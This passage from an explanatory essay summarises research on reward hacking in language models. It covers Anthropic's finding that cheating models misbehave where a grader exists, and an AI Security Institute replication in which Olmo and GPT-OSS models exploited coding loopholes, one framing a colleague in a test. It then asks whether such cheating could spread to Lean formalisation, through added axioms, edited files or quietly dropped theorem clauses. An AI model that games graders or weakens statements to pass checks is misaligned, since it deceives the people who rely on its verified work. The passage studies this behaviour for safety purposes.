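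The model misbehaved when there was a clear grader or some other way to earn a high score. In tests without either, it appeared aligned, and the researchers found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or sabotage research. They think the training plausibly shows what could happen if developers made no serious effort to prevent reward hacking, so the results don't describe how Anthropic's released models normally behave.

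Transfer was much less consistent in a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) used open models to repeat a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also misbehaved elsewhere. They trained two Olmo models and two GPT-OSS models on programming tasks with three known loopholes. As a baseline, they ran the same training with the loopholes closed.

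When the prompt described the loopholes and told the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat under most training settings. When the models had learned about the loopholes from synthetic documents, only the Olmo models learned to cheat. The effects on other behaviour varied. In the document-based runs, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model had the highest overall rate of misaligned answers, 12.8 per cent, mostly from one test in which it could frame a colleague. That model's baseline had also drifted slightly towards misalignment, which makes the effect of cheating less certain. In further runs that combined documents and prompts, the largest GPT-OSS model became less misaligned than its baseline.

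Neither study tested whether a model that had learned to cheat on other tasks would then mistranslate mathematics. Lean does give an immediate and unambiguous verdict, which is the feature that mattered in Anthropic's tests. It is therefore plausible that cheating would carry over to formalisation when a model works with Lean and treats acceptance as its score. This is less plausible when someone asks for a translation in conversation and no program checks the answer.

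Special-casing a test or tampering with a grader resembles adding an axiom or editing the rest of a Lean file, which `comparator` is designed to catch. Quietly dropping a clause from a theorem takes a different skill, and a model that is good at the first kind of cheating may not be inclined towards the second. Anthropic could test whether one leads to the other by giving the cheating model and its earlier copy the same hard theorems to formalise. It would tell the models in half of the prompts that the score depends on whether Lean accepts their work, and in the other half that a mathematician will read the statement. If the cheating model weakened more theorems than its earlier copy, and mainly under the first kind of prompt, that would be direct evidence that learned reward hacking carries over to formalisation.
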